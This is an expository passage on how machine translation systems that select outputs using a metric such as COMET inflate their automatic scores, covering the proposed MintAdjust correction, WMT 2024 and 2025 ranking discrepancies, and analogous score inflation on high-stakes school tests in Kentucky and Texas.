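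Their correction, MintAdjust, uses a statistical model fitted to translations that were chosen without any metric. The model predicts a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. When a system has used COMET to choose its output, MintAdjust replaces the real COMET score with the predicted one. If the real score is 88 but the other metrics would normally go with a score of 85, MintAdjust records about 85. The three-point difference measures how far COMET has departed from its usual relationship with the other metrics, so the metrics don't need to be put on a common scale.

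They tested it on human ratings for 11 language pairs from a 2024 competition. One entrant, a version of Tower-v2, had used COMET to choose its translations. The accuracy figures show how closely each metric matched people in ranking this entrant against the others, including how confident the ranking was:

| Metric | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
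| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The gain is tiny. A variant that used only metrics with access to a reference translation and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 against all rivals, but it was the best of many variants tried on the same data. The correction also can't remove the errors that the input metrics share with COMET.

The uncorrected scores are more surprising. COMET was used to choose the outputs, yet it ranked the entrant at least as accurately as MetricX did. The metric that disagreed most with COMET, chrF, was by far the least accurate.

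### Automatic and human rankings

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition that ranks systems by both metrics and human ratings. In 2024, the Tower-v2 entrant ranked first in every language pair by the metrics, but not in all of them by human ratings.

The following year, the organizers averaged the scores from two language-model judges and three trained metrics. They warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the resulting ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared that ranking with human ratings in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, had come first on the metrics in all but one language pair. Human raters placed it considerably lower and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro best overall.

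Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best entrant in the class for open models of up to 20 billion parameters, but the metrics exaggerated its quality, and averaging five of them didn't prevent this.

The two rankings show which system benefited from the metrics, but not how. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding. Shy-hunyuan-MT's entry doesn't list it, but does list preference optimization, which can also train a system towards a metric. Kocmi and colleagues mention that some teams used one of the competition's own judging methods as a reward, but don't name those teams.

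Disagreement between metrics was also too common to be useful for flagging particular bad translations. For each paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems into tenths on every metric. In 56% of cases, the metrics placed the same translation at least four tenths apart, and in 24% at least six. Obvious faults, such as copying the source text or writing in the wrong language, explained little of the disagreement.

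### High-stakes and low-stakes school tests

Education researchers compared one measure with another long before language models existed. When a state rewards or punishes schools for their test results, teachers have a reason to concentrate on that test. Scores can then rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject does, which researchers call score inflation. To detect it, they compare the gains with those on an audit test, which covers the same subject but has no consequences for the school.

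In 1998, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron of the RAND Corporation compared gains on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, with gains on an audit test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils. Schools received cash rewards or sanctions based on their KIRIS results. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about 0.76 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to roughly the 78th percentile of two years earlier, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores hardly changed. In mathematics, NAEP scores improved between 1992 and 1996, but the KIRIS gains were about four times as large.

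Stephen Klein and colleagues, also at RAND, found a similar pattern in Texas in 2000. Gains on the state's test were generally much larger than on NAEP, where Texan pupils improved about as much as pupils nationwide, except in fourth-grade mathematics. Inflation also changed the comparison between groups. The state test showed the gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils closing quickly, while NAEP showed a larger gap that was growing slightly.

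The tests cover different material, which can explain some of the difference. If a state's test follows its curriculum and teachers teach that curriculum well, pupils may learn a great deal that NAEP doesn't test. This explanation is weaker for Kentucky's reading scores, because the state had modelled KIRIS partly on NAEP's framework, and a large improvement in reading should show up at least a little on another reading test. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result, but if their effort stays equally low from year to year, it doesn't affect the gain.

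An earlier study by Koretz and three colleagues (1991) largely avoids the problem of content. When a large school district replaced its commercial test with a competitor's, third-grade mathematics results immediately fell by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which the district had once trusted, and they scored about half a year below the pupils who had taken it before the switch. Teachers and pupils had adapted to whichever test was in use, and the pupils hadn't become better at mathematics in general.

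The district's yearly results give more information about timing than a comparison of finished systems can, but the researchers gave the old test only once. They could tell that the recovery was inflated, but not in which of the four years the inflation began. Kentucky's two NAEP reading tests were two years apart, so they can't show exactly when inflation began there either.
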